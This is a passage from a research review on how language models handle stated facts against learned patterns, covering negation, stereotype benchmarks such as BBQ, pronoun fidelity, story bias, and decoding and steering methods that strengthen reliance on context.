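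Pythia-160M is the model most likely to have failed to represent negation, since it preferred a false capital no less often when told that the city was not the capital. Negation may still have caused small changes in log-odds that the published rates don't show. It is also unclear whether BERT fails to represent negation, because Zhou and colleagues cite later studies in which some models of its type responded to negation when they had enough context.

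By contrast, *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models more often misjudged true statements as hallucinations when the statements contained a negation. The researchers also found little internal distinction between the negated and original text, and suggest that the models treat "not" as just another word instead of reversing the meaning. Judging whether a statement is supported is a different task from completing a sentence, so a model might represent negation well enough for one but not the other.

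Models' accuracy also depends on how a text expresses the negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports very different accuracy when the same negation is written as a prefix rather than with the word "not". Zhou and colleagues studied only explicit words such as "not", so their finding may not extend to words like "unhappy" or "seldom".

The only evidence here for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 is their answers. When they changed an answer, the new one belonged to the right category about 95% of the time, so they were not just replacing the original with a random word. But their answers cannot explain why they repeated the original at other times.

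### Training models on negation

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It takes the change that "not" already makes to a model's scores and enlarges it until another answer wins. With z for the scores of all possible next tokens, the training target is

target = z(original) + β × [z(negated) − z(original)]

where β is at least 1. Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 4 on the original question, and 8 and 5 on the negated one. "Not" has then lowered "Madrid" by 2 and raised "Paris" by 1, which is too little. The method requires the new winner to lead by a set fraction of the original lead. If that fraction is a half, "Paris" has to lead by 3, which takes β = 3 and gives target scores of 4 for "Madrid" and 7 for "Paris". A more confident original answer therefore calls for a larger correction. A second part of the training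 penalises changes to the model's answers on ordinary questions.

After training on one of the six datasets, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer on negated questions from that dataset 96.6% of the time, up from 58.1%. On the other five, the rate rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. The model's accuracy on the original questions and its general abilities hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers raised the rates just as much, but the model learned to rely on stock replies. On the training dataset's questions, a single answer made up an average of about 92% of its replies within each category.

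ALiT teaches a model to reject an answer when the question contains a negation. In a story, the negation is more likely to be in the text. CondaQA tests this with 14,182 question-answer pairs about Wikipedia passages, which express negation in more than 200 ways, including "a lack of" and "instead of". Each question is asked about the original passage and three edited versions, one that paraphrases the negation, one that changes what it applies to and one that removes it. A model that ignores the negation may get some versions right by luck, but seldom all of them.

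Rezaei and Blanco tried to improve BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with two training tasks that need no human labels. In one, the model is given a sentence and predicts whether the next one contains a negation. In the other, it is given two sentences and predicts whether the second is the real continuation of the first. The false continuations are real ones with a negation added or removed. For example, the real continuation of "The computer screen stayed blank" is "It didn't display any images", and the false one is "It displayed some images".

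The researchers made these changes with grammatical rules, which worked in 96 of the 100 examples they checked. They had also tried GPT-4 and Llama-2, but both kept altering other words to preserve the original meaning. Rezaei and Blanco suspect that training the models to be truthful made them less likely to write sentences that contradict real facts.

The extra training improved accuracy on CondaQA by 1.8 to 9.1 percentage points. BERT-large's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.9% with the second task, but only to 50.3% with both tasks. The share of questions it answered correctly for all versions of a passage rose from 3.6% to 11.1% with the second task. This share stayed between about 3% and 4% for the smaller BERT-base, while it reached 42.2% for UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 3 billion parameters and none of this extra training.

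## Stereotypes against stated details about people

A stereotype links a group of people with a trait or a role, and training data repeats many such links. If a text mentions a nurse without giving the nurse's gender and a model writes "she", the model has filled a gap. This reveals the model's prior, which is what it favours before it has any evidence, but does not contradict the text. If the text has already called the nurse "he", writing "she" is an override. Much of the research on stereotypes measures gap-filling, which can be harmful but cannot show how a model treats a stated fact. The stereotype that surgeons are men does not explain the overrides in the altered surgeon riddle, because the answer "his mother" goes against it.

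### The same question with and without the answer

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Parrish and colleagues introduced in *BBQ* (2021), separately tests whether models use stereotypes to fill in missing details and whether they let stereotypes override stated ones. GenderBench's *Bbq*, the documentation for a later set of gender-bias tests, includes one of the benchmark's items, which comes in three forms. In this item, a board meeting could not start at 9am because a man and a woman were late, and the question is who the secretary was.

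| Form | What the passage adds | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Nothing | Not enough information |
| Disambiguated, confirms the stereotype | The man was running the meeting and the woman was taking the notes | The woman |
| Disambiguated, contradicts the stereotype | The opposite roles | The man |

A model that names the woman as the secretary in the ambiguous version has filled in a detail the text leaves out. If it still names her when the text says the man took the notes, it has overridden the text, although answering correctly also requires inferring that the note-taker was the secretary.

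A wrong answer to the contradicting form could also come from ordinary trouble with reading. Researchers therefore compare it with the confirming form, which needs the same reading:

accuracy gap = accuracy on confirming passages − accuracy on contradicting passages

A model that scores 95% and 90% has a gap of 5 percentage points. A model that ignored the passages and always chose the stereotype would score 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points, while one that guessed would have no gap. If the three forms were equally common, the last two models would each get a third of all items right, so overall accuracy would not distinguish them.

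The models in the original study were up to 3.4 points more accurate when the right answer matched a stereotype. On items about gender, the gap was over 5 points for most of the models.

### Strong priors that give way to the text

For *BanglaBBQ*, Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026) wrote new items about stereotypes common in Bangladesh, such as those about divorced women, graduates of religious schools and people with mental illness. They kept items that Bangladeshi students recognised as reflecting common attitudes, and used 360 of them in both English and Bangla. They tested two closed models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two small open ones, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, all with reasoning mode off or absent.

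All four models leaned towards the stereotype when the passage left the answer open. GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered "unknown" to only 37% of the ambiguous questions in English, and its published bias score implies that about 88% of its other answers followed the stereotype. When the passage settled the answer, its accuracy gap was only 0.3 points in English and 0.2 in Bangla. Gemini's gap was no more than 0.1 points in either direction. A strong stereotype can therefore shape a model's answers to ambiguous questions and still almost never override an explicit statement.

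The Qwen3 models also did well on the new items in English, with gaps of 1.2 points or less. In Bangla, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 98.3% when the passage confirmed the stereotype to 94.2% when it contradicted it.

Gomes and colleagues also adapted 140 of BBQ's own question patterns, replacing American details such as Walmart with local ones. Both Qwen3 models had clear gaps on these, from 0.039 to 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy figures in the table were calculated from the published averages and gaps.

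| Model and language | Passage confirms the stereotype | Passage contradicts it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, English | 92% | 88% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B, Bangla | 87% | 81% | 6.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 92% | 88% | 3.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B, Bangla | 89% | 83% | 6.3 points |

Gomes and colleagues did not run closed models on the adapted items, so these results do not show that closed models resist stereotypes better on them. The adapted items also seem harder, since the Qwen3 models made more mistakes on them even when the passage confirmed the stereotype.

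Only part of the gap comes from overrides. A model also loses accuracy if it answers "unknown" more often when the passage contradicts a stereotype. Gomes and colleagues published a second score that compares how often a model chose the stereotypical answer and its opposite. Combined with the accuracy figures, this score implies that naming the wrong person more often accounts for only about 1 of the 3.9 points for Qwen3-8B in English. In Bangla, naming the wrong person accounts for more than half the gap in both models.

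### What makes the gap larger or smaller

Stereotypes should have more influence when a passage is harder for a model to use. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) tested this by adding the kinds of mistakes people make in a second language. One of its tests was WinoBias, in which a model must work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. At a 30% error rate, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.8 points when the right answer fitted a stereotype and by 8.7 to 11.3 points when it contradicted one. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by 2.9 to 4.6 points. The mistakes seem to weaken the evidence in the sentence while leaving the stereotype intact. However, some WinoBias sentences take common sense to resolve, so their answers are not always stated facts.

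In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), models were slightly more accurate on BBQ items about race and social class when the answer matched a stereotype, but five of six models were more accurate on items about race and gender when the answer contradicted one. Later training against familiar stereotypes about race and gender may have overcorrected these models, but the comparison doesn't test this.

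Training models to reason has had mixed effects. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) compared three ordinary chat models with models of the same size and family trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. In all three pairs, the reasoning model was more accurate when the passage settled the answer. The accuracy gap shrank from 10.8 to 5.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair and from 3.7 to 1.2 in the 32-billion pair, but grew from 5.4 to 7.5 in the Llama pair. These figures show the gap's size but not its direction, and the reasoning examples were not the only difference in the models' training.

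Reasoning did more harm when the passage left the answer open, and all three reasoning models were less accurate on these passages than their counterparts. In one example, a model first concluded correctly that the answer was unknown, then added assumptions about age and technology and chose the stereotyped answer. Luo and colleagues had people check 300 reasoning texts. These reviewers judged that 85% repeated a stereotype that the passage did not support and 74% brought in irrelevant or invented information.

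The leading models of early 2026 score so high on BBQ itself that there is little room for a gap. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 99.7% for Claude Opus. If that score covers the whole benchmark, and a quarter of its passages contradict a stereotype, the gap could be at most about 1.2 points. But BBQ has been public since 2021, so models may have seen its questions in training, and short multiple-choice items make it easy to follow a stated fact.

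A model could score high on ambiguous items by answering "unknown" to everything, so a high score on those items alone would mean less. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) found that prompts meant to reduce bias raised accuracy on ambiguous items but sharply lowered it when the passage gave the answer. A model that refuses to name the woman as the secretary after reading that she took the notes also ignores a stated fact, though not because of a stereotype.

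### Pronouns that the text declares

Pronouns are the clearest test, because the text can state which ones to use and the model only has to use them. In *MISGENDERED*, Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023) began each example with a declaration such as "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself". The model then filled in a missing pronoun in a sentence about Aamari, choosing from eleven sets of pronouns, so guessing would have scored about 9%.

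Models of up to about 7 billion parameters used a person's stated pronouns correctly 75.9% of the time on average for "he" and "she", 34.2% for singular "they" and 7.7% for newer pronouns such as "xe". Aamari's stated pronoun was "xe", but GPT-J filled four blanks with "he", "her", "their" and "his", and got only "xemself" right. It seems to have chosen a common pronoun for each sentence separately rather than consistently treating Aamari as one gender.

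The newer pronouns are difficult for models partly because they are rare. In C4, a collection of web text used to train one of the model families, masculine pronouns occur 220 times as often as the "xe" set. Adding examples of correct use to the prompt raised accuracy on the newer pronouns to as much as 64.7%.

Results for common pronouns are better evidence of overrides, because the models had learned these words well. The models were almost three times as accurate at using "he" for people with masculine names as for people with feminine names. Each person's pronouns were stated equally clearly in both cases, so the association between name and gender must have influenced the answers.

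### When the text mentions a second person

In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could keep track of pronouns when a text discusses more than one person. Their dataset, RUFF, contains over 5 million short texts built around 60 occupations. In one, an accountant has eaten a big meal "so her stomach was full". The next sentence may use "their" for a tired taxpayer. The model then has to fill in the missing pronoun in a sentence about the accountant's charges for preparing tax returns, where only "her" is correct.

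The researchers first showed the models only the final sentence to measure each model's prior, and all 37 tended to favour "he", "him" or "his". When the researchers restored the sentence introducing the accountant's pronoun, every model beat chance and the best reached 95% accuracy. But adding one sentence about another person lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Two people who tried a sample of the test items with up to five extra sentences were right 99.8% of the time.

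When the text mentioned no one but the accountant, the models could have scored well by repeating the only pronoun. Their high scores in those cases are therefore weak evidence that they had linked "her" to the accountant.

To find out why models failed, Gautam and colleagues compared each wrong answer with the other person's pronoun and with the model's prior, meaning the pronoun it chose without any context. If the model wrote "their" in the tax example, it had repeated the taxpayer's pronoun. If it wrote "his" and its prior was also "his", it had fallen back on that prior. The researchers left out cases where both explanations predicted the same word.

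Repetition was the main cause of errors in most models. In models that predict text from left to right, as current chatbots do, the share of errors caused by repetition rose with each extra sentence, to just under 85%. Larger models generally repeated the wrong pronoun more and relied on their prior less. BERT-type models relied more on their prior as the text grew longer.

In most of these failures, the competing word comes from the context rather than from training data, so they are not overrides. The 34-point fall mostly reflects a serious failure to tell people apart, and stereotyping probably accounts for only a small part of it.

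Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, repeated both pronoun tests with six models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Their average accuracy across these tests and three other datasets was 31% higher in relative terms than the original models'. Accuracy still fell when the text mentioned another person. Some of the gain came from following instructions better, since most of the original models had not been trained as assistants. Llama-70B, the only one that had been, got worse at using declared pronouns and at the version of RUFF with one person.

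### Repetition and bias inside the network

Comparing answers cannot show whether the stated pronoun, the latest pronoun and the stereotype all influence the same prediction. In June 2026, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for all three inside models that predict text from left to right. In their main example, the text calls a technician "they" and then a customer "she", and the model has to supply a pronoun for the technician. They considered three possible mechanisms:

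- Group binding stores the technician together with the stated pronoun and gives "they".
- Recency repeats the latest pronoun and gives "she".
- Stereotype relies on the association between technicians and men and gives "he".

As in path patching, the researchers copied part of a model's internal activity from a run on one text into a run on another. If that part carried the stereotype, for example, the answer should change to the pronoun the stereotype predicts for the first text. The researchers used a training procedure to search for the part that produced the predicted changes most reliably.

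They found such a part for each mechanism in all six models they searched this way. At the best layer, the resulting answers matched the prediction in 60% to 100% of cases. The part for recency was distinct, but the parts for group binding and stereotype overlapped, so copying either one had similar effects. That makes sense if both mechanisms attach a pronoun to an occupation and differ only in where the pronoun comes from.

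To see how the mechanisms combine, the researchers used a formula that adds up their contributions to each pronoun's score:

score(pronoun) = G if the text gives it to this person + R if it is the latest pronoun + S if it fits the stereotype

Suppose, with invented weights, that G is 2, R is 1.5 and S is 1. If each supports a different pronoun, "they" has a probability of about 51%, "she" 31% and "he" 19%. If the customer's pronoun is also "he", recency and stereotype both support "he", and its score rises to 2.5. The probability of "he" is then 59%, and that of "they" only 36%. A stereotype too weak to determine the answer alone can therefore do so when a second person's pronoun agrees with it. Gautam and colleagues had to leave these cases out of their comparison of errors.

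The fitted formula reproduced the pronoun probabilities of ten models with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Trinley and colleagues describe this as explaining 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour. That overstates the result, because even poor explanations score highly on this measure. The formula still scored between 0.700 and 0.980 with both recency and stereotype removed.

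Removing group binding barely lowered the similarity for most models, and in one case raised it from 0.953 to 0.975. The researchers conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype and that group binding can add noise. The rise is an odd basis for the second claim, because a formula that includes group binding can always give it a weight of zero. The rise may reflect how well the researchers fitted the formula more than how the network works.

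Their tests on attention heads point to a larger role for group binding. They looked for heads that carried the technician's pronoun whichever person the text mentioned first. Removing 11 such heads from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model cut accuracy from 94% to 16%. Removing 29 from Qwen-7B cut it from 88% to 30%, while removing the same number at random made little difference. In Llama-8B, however, accuracy fell only from 100% to 96%.

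In most models, repetition seemed to depend on many heads with small effects. But in Qwen-7B, removing a single head associated with copying the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. Llama-8B also improved, but the paper reports a gain of 40 points, while the accuracies it gives, 48% and 76%, differ by 28. The researchers take these gains as evidence that repeating a word competes with retrieving the right one. Their example for this test makes that harder to accept, because the technician's own pronoun comes last, so repeating it would be correct. Each test also used only 50 texts.

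So the interventions support the idea that several influences compete, but they do not isolate a component that only produces stereotypes. The overlap with group binding suggests that removing heads that supply the stereotypical pronoun is risky, because the same heads may also supply the stated one.

### Characters in generated stories

A model that writes a story has to invent most of the details about its characters, and it can base them on stereotypes. Le Jeune and colleagues collected about 650,000 stories of around 200 words from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a gender, religion or income level, and a situation, such as a job interview. Other models then identified the character's remaining attributes from the story.

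The researchers looked for pairs of attributes in which the second appeared at least twice as often alongside the first as it did overall. They found 1,580 such associations, which 247 people in the UK rated for harm. Each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. More capable models did no better, even though some had almost perfect scores on BBQ. But the prompts never stated, for example, that a Jewish character worked outside finance, so none of these associations overrode a stated fact. The contrast with BBQ resembles GPT-4.1-mini's results, where a strong prior was visible only when the text left something unstated.

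In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) specified personality traits in story prompts but left gender open. They collected 148,082 children's stories from five models and counted male and female names and other gendered words. When the prompt requested no trait, about 72% of the gendered words in GPT-4o's stories were male. Traits that psychologists associate with women, such as empathy, lowered this to about 61%, while traits associated with men raised it to about 76%. Because the prompts left gender open, a story that followed the stereotype, such as one about an empathetic girl, did not contradict any stated detail.

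In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models. The prompts were identical except that they requested a story for either a daughter or a son. This design is more realistic because parents often specify the child a story is for. Stories for sons used words related to agency, such as achievement words, 8.5% more often than stories for daughters, and words related to warmth and community 6.7% less often. These differences are consistent but small. Agency words appeared about 35 times per thousand words in stories for sons and 32 times in stories for daughters, a difference of less than half a word in a 150-word story. The prompts did not mention the child's interests, so there was no stated preference for the models to override.

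The researchers also looked for the cause of the difference inside a small Llama model. They could tell from its internal activity whether the story was for a daughter or a son. But swapping that activity between prompts changed the stories' language no more reliably than a random change of the same size, so they did not find the cause.

A test for overrides would need a prompt that states a detail defying a stereotype, such as a timid boy whose sister repairs engines. Researchers could then count how often a model makes the boy brave or has him repair the engines. They would also need a matching prompt about a timid girl whose brother repairs engines, because models may lose details in any story. The difference between the error rates on the two prompts would be the equivalent of BBQ's accuracy gap.

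None of these three studies makes that comparison. Masoudian and colleagues came closest when they asked 58 people to rate how well a sample of 280 stories expressed the requested traits. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o averaged 3.8 and the smallest model 3.0, so the traits did not always come through clearly. The prompts left gender open, so the ratings cannot show whether models are more likely to drop a requested trait when it goes against a stereotype. A model can make such a change, as GPT-3.5 did in one of the gender-swapped fairy tales.

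## Prompts and decoding methods that restore the stated fact

When a familiar pattern outweighs a stated fact, rewording the prompt can change the result without retraining the model. So can decoding methods, which alter the scores of possible next tokens, and steering methods, which alter the activity inside the network. Any of these could also make a model accept a false passage or miss the trick in a genuine riddle, so a fair test has to measure the harm as well as the benefit.

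### What a prompt makes the model do

The simplest prompt warns the model that something is unusual. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, tested the hint "An unusual condition is given. Do not overinterpret" on 52 altered maths problems from Jang and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 67.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 46.5% to 50.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but stayed at about 48% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Yan and colleagues' guarantee that their puzzles contained no mistakes raised average accuracy by only about 5 points. Hinting that a condition is unusual may work better than promising that nothing is wrong, but the two tests used different models and problems.

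The hint did no clear harm on ordinary problems from the 2025 AIME competition, where accuracy changed by between −1.3 and +5.3 points. But competition problems are meant to be read literally, so they can't show the most likely harm, which is that a model told not to overinterpret might take a genuine riddle literally and miss its trick. Also, someone can truthfully give the hint only if they already know that the problem contains an unusual condition.

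Another approach is to have the model restate the facts. Quoting every premise did not help Claude Sonnet 4 with the surgeon riddle. Yamin and colleagues got much better results by having the model extract a causal chain, but not when it answered with a reversed story still in its context. A restatement may therefore help most when it replaces the familiar wording. Rewriting the chameleon puzzle to be about football fans had a similar effect.

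A prompt can also tell the model to treat the text as authoritative. This works very well when the answer is a name to copy, as in Jeripity Venkata's tests. It works less well when the model has to combine several facts, as in Yamin and colleagues' stories with surprising causes, because the instruction doesn't make the model work out what the text implies.

### Stating the goal before answering

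A fourth kind of prompt makes the model write down the goal before it recommends anything. The main evidence comes from the car wash question, a boundary case because nobody states that the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Some prompts included STAR, a job interview framework that asks for the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Jo ran each version of the prompt 20 times.

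| Prompt | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role, plus facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| Role, plus STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 |

The added facts, which included the car's model and its location in the user's driveway, helped much less than STAR, which gave the model no new information about the problem. With STAR and the role alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes and as getting the person there in the three failures. Once the model has written that the car must go, that requirement is part of the context and can influence every later word.

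Seventeen successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%. The last two rows of the table each improve on the row above, by two trials and one trial respectively, which is too few to show that the extra material helped. Jo also found that the model corrected itself less often after a wrong answer with STAR than without it, but this comparison rests on only three failures with STAR.

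The same framework worked much less well in a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, added it to the prompt of InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. That prompt ran to more than 60 lines, with rules about style, length and the use of numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 100 trials of a confirmation run with the original ten-line prompt. With the InterviewMate prompt, it did so in none of 20 trials for one user profile and six of 20 for another.

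Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one response from a separate test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked out that the car had to be there and ended up recommending driving. The trial counts only partly fit this explanation, because with the first profile none of the 20 responses mentioned, even at the end, that the car was needed. The prompt also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. Separating these causes would require changing one instruction at a time.

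Neither study can show how well STAR works in general, because both used a single question and models from one company. The follow-up did not test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it is unknown how much the framework contributed to the perfect score. Neither study included a version where walking was right, such as the trip to buy a gift card that Li and colleagues used, so a prompt that simply made the model favour driving would have scored just as well.

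Evidence from more questions suggests that prompts can help with implied conditions. Wu and colleagues report that prompts alone closed much of the gap on their questions about impossible plans, and that models often knew the relevant fact when asked about it separately. But a prompt has to do more than make the model notice a problem. Without these prompts, GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but still went along with the plan in 44.0% of its answers, and it avoided the trap in only 27.1%.

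### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding, a method from 2023, strengthens the influence of a text without changing a word of it. For each new token, a program runs the model twice, once with the passage and once without it. It then combines the two scores for every possible token:

final score = (1 + α) × score with context − α × score without context

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. The table shows an invented example with α = 1.

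| Answer | Score with context | Score without context | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The template's answer | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2 × 3.0 − 3.0 = 3.0 |
| The stated answer | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |

With the context, the template's answer leads by 0.5, so ordinary decoding would choose it. After the correction, the stated answer leads by 1.5, or odds of about 4.5 to 1. The passage raised the stated answer's score by 2.0 and left the other unchanged, and the method adds α times that shift. The stated answer's lead is therefore −0.5 + 2.0α, so any α above 0.25 changes the choice. If the passage had not moved the scores, no value of α would help. The training method ALiT uses the same idea to enlarge the effect of "not".

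A fixed α strengthens the context's influence on every token, including words like "the" that need no correction. *FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using passages edited to replace the true answer with a false one. With context-aware decoding, the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that followed the passage rose from 70.2% to 81.6%, but overall accuracy, which also covered questions without a passage, fell from 34.5% to 30.3%.

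Their own method, FIDES, chooses a new α for each token. It raises α when the runs with and without the passage differ in predictions or internal activity, and when the prediction changes a lot between the middle and last layers. On average, α was 0.84 for words in the answer and 0.25 for function words such as "the". With FIDES, Llama-3-8B followed the passage 88.2% of the time, and its overall accuracy rose to 43.4%. Part of this advantage may come from a weaker correction, since the fixed version used α = 1.5 in at least one test.

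Both methods run the model twice, which roughly doubles the computation, and FIDES adds another 8% to 11%. Their accuracy also depends on what the passage contains. When Yu and colleagues made half of the retrieved documents irrelevant, accuracy fell by 12.8 points with ordinary decoding, 14.1 with context-aware decoding and 5.7 with FIDES. They acknowledge that FIDES will follow the passage even if it is false.

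Altered riddles pose a different problem because they have no separate passage to remove. If the program removed the whole surgeon story and left only the final question, it would lose both the stated fact and the clues that suggest "his mother". Strengthening everything the story contributes could therefore strengthen the template too. The program would need to find the deciding words and remove only those.

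### Finding the neglected word

CoDA, the decoding method from Zhang and colleagues, searches for those words by masking parts of the prompt one after another. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a famous African machine learning researcher, and the model Qwen answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. If "African" has little influence on the answer, masking it should leave Bengio about as probable as before.

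For each masked version, CoDA compares the probable next tokens with those for the full prompt. It ignores any token with less than 1% of the top candidate's probability. The comparison produces a score that indicates whether the model is neglecting the masked word. Once CoDA has identified such a word, it ranks the candidates that are probable in both versions by

score = log p(token | full prompt) − log p(token | masked prompt)

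A name scores zero if "African" doesn't change its probability, and above zero if "African" makes it more probable. In the earlier example, the template's answer would score 3.0 − 3.0 = 0 and the stated answer 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0. These scores rank names in the same order as context-aware decoding with an extremely large α. CoDA has to discard improbable tokens first because otherwise a nonsense word whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would score higher than every sensible answer.

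The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers with ordinary decoding and with CoDA.

| Task | Llama-2-7B | With CoDA | Mistral-7B | With CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a required unusual ending | 28.8% | 41.9% | 31.3% | 42.5% |
| Passages with a swapped answer | 8.5% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Dates of invented events | 41.4% | 65.0% | 39.5% | 61.2% |
| Statements made of random tokens | 20.8% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 49.5% |

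On the proverbs, which come from MemoTrap, step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's score only to 30.1%, and asking the model to review its own answer raised it to 34.7%. CoDA did better than both, but Llama still got more than half of the proverbs wrong. CoDA's gains also shrank as the common pattern became more frequent or longer relative to the rare condition. This limit follows from the method, since a condition that barely changes the probabilities leaves little for CoDA to amplify.

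The wording of the prompt may matter more than the decoding method. In the FIDES tests, Yu and colleagues report that Llama followed swapped passages 66.8% of the time with ordinary decoding. The same version did so 8.5% of the time in the CoDA tests. The FIDES prompt included two worked examples and an instruction to use only the references. The tests also differed in other ways, but the 58-point gap is much larger than the 18-point gain from CoDA. All these tasks contain a condition to which the model gives too little weight, so they cannot show how CoDA affects prompts where the model already takes every condition into account.

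### Steering the network's activity

Steering works earlier in the computation, usually by adding a vector to the network's activity, as Farahani and colleagues did. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculated such a vector from pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contained only a question, and the other put a false passage before it. The vector is the difference between the average activity for the two kinds of prompt, taken from the layer where the averages differed most in direction. Adding the vector makes the model rely more on its memory, and subtracting it makes the model rely more on the passage.

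Steering towards the passage raised the share of answers that followed it in all four models tested. On swapped passages, the smallest gain was for Llama-3.1-8B, from 49.4% to 55.5%, and the largest was for Qwen3-8B, from 36.7% to 56.0%. The steering vector also worked on some tasks not used to create it. In Llama, it raised the share of proverbs with the required ending from 30.0% to 53.3%. On CounterFact, another set of false facts, the share of Llama's answers that followed the text rose only from 60.0% to 60.7%.

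Lou and colleagues also tested steering towards context when no passage contradicted the model. On questions that the unsteered model always answered correctly, steering reduced accuracy to between 85.5% and 91.7%, depending on the dataset. A program that always steered towards context would therefore get roughly one in seven to one in twelve of these questions wrong.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found a different side effect. Steering models of up to 8 billion parameters towards context made them more likely to use irrelevant or misleading material in a passage. Steering preserved their fluency, scores on general tests and ability to answer without a passage. The two studies disagree about answers without a passage, perhaps because they used different vectors and strengths. Both found that steering harmed performance on tasks closely related to the one it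 was meant to improve. A general test of knowledge or mathematics might miss this harm.

Most of these tests swap a single name, which is much simpler than a story. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) also tests longer passages. It steers models by adjusting a few features from sparse autoencoders, for example eight in Gemma-2-9B. Settings chosen on simple swapped answers also made models more faithful to FaithEval's counterfactual passages, each designed as a whole to support an unusual answer. Steering can evidently help with longer, more coherent text, but these passages still test facts rather than plots.

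### Steering compared with a written hint

Lee and colleagues' STARS method for reasoning models combines steering with prompting. A program monitors the model's internal activity for sudden jumps during reasoning. If the activity also reverses direction, the program inserts a sentence into the reasoning, such as "Let's double-check if this direction is valid and grounded in the text." If the model seems to have returned to an earlier state, the program instead inserts a sentence about the reasoning going in circles.

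They compared STARS with the one-line hint about an unusual condition on the 52 altered maths problems.

| Model | No help | Written hint | STARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.5% | 50.4% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1% | 47.7% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.5% | 67.7% | 58.9% |

The hint was 9 points better than STARS for Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, while STARS did better for the other two. Each problem is worth about 2 points, so STARS helped Qwen3-4B solve roughly one more problem. Lee and colleagues suggest that a hint helps when the model misreads the problem at the start, but that it cannot correct reasoning that drifts later. This would fit Jang and colleagues' observation that wrong solutions moved gradually towards the original problem.

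STARS had little effect on ordinary tasks. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.8 points. The gain on mathematics is less certain than it looks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers tried nine combinations of thresholds and kept the one that scored highest on both the altered problems and the 2024 AIME. Choosing settings by their test scores usually overstates how well a method works. All nine combinations beat the unsteered model on the altered problems, but six of the other eight did worse than the unsteered model on the AIME.

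### The cost of always following the passage

All the methods that make a model rely more on the text can lead it to a wrong answer when the text is false. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this with 3,629 questions about news events. Each question came with a true passage, a false one and one that lacked the answer. One false passage named Julian Castro as Joe Biden's choice for health secretary in December 2020.

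A Baseline prompt told models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed if the two disagreed. A Verify prompt told them to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to base their answer mainly on it. The table covers events from before the models' training data ended.

| Model | False answers adopted, Baseline | False answers adopted, Verify | Correct with a true passage, Baseline | Correct with a true passage, Verify |
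|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

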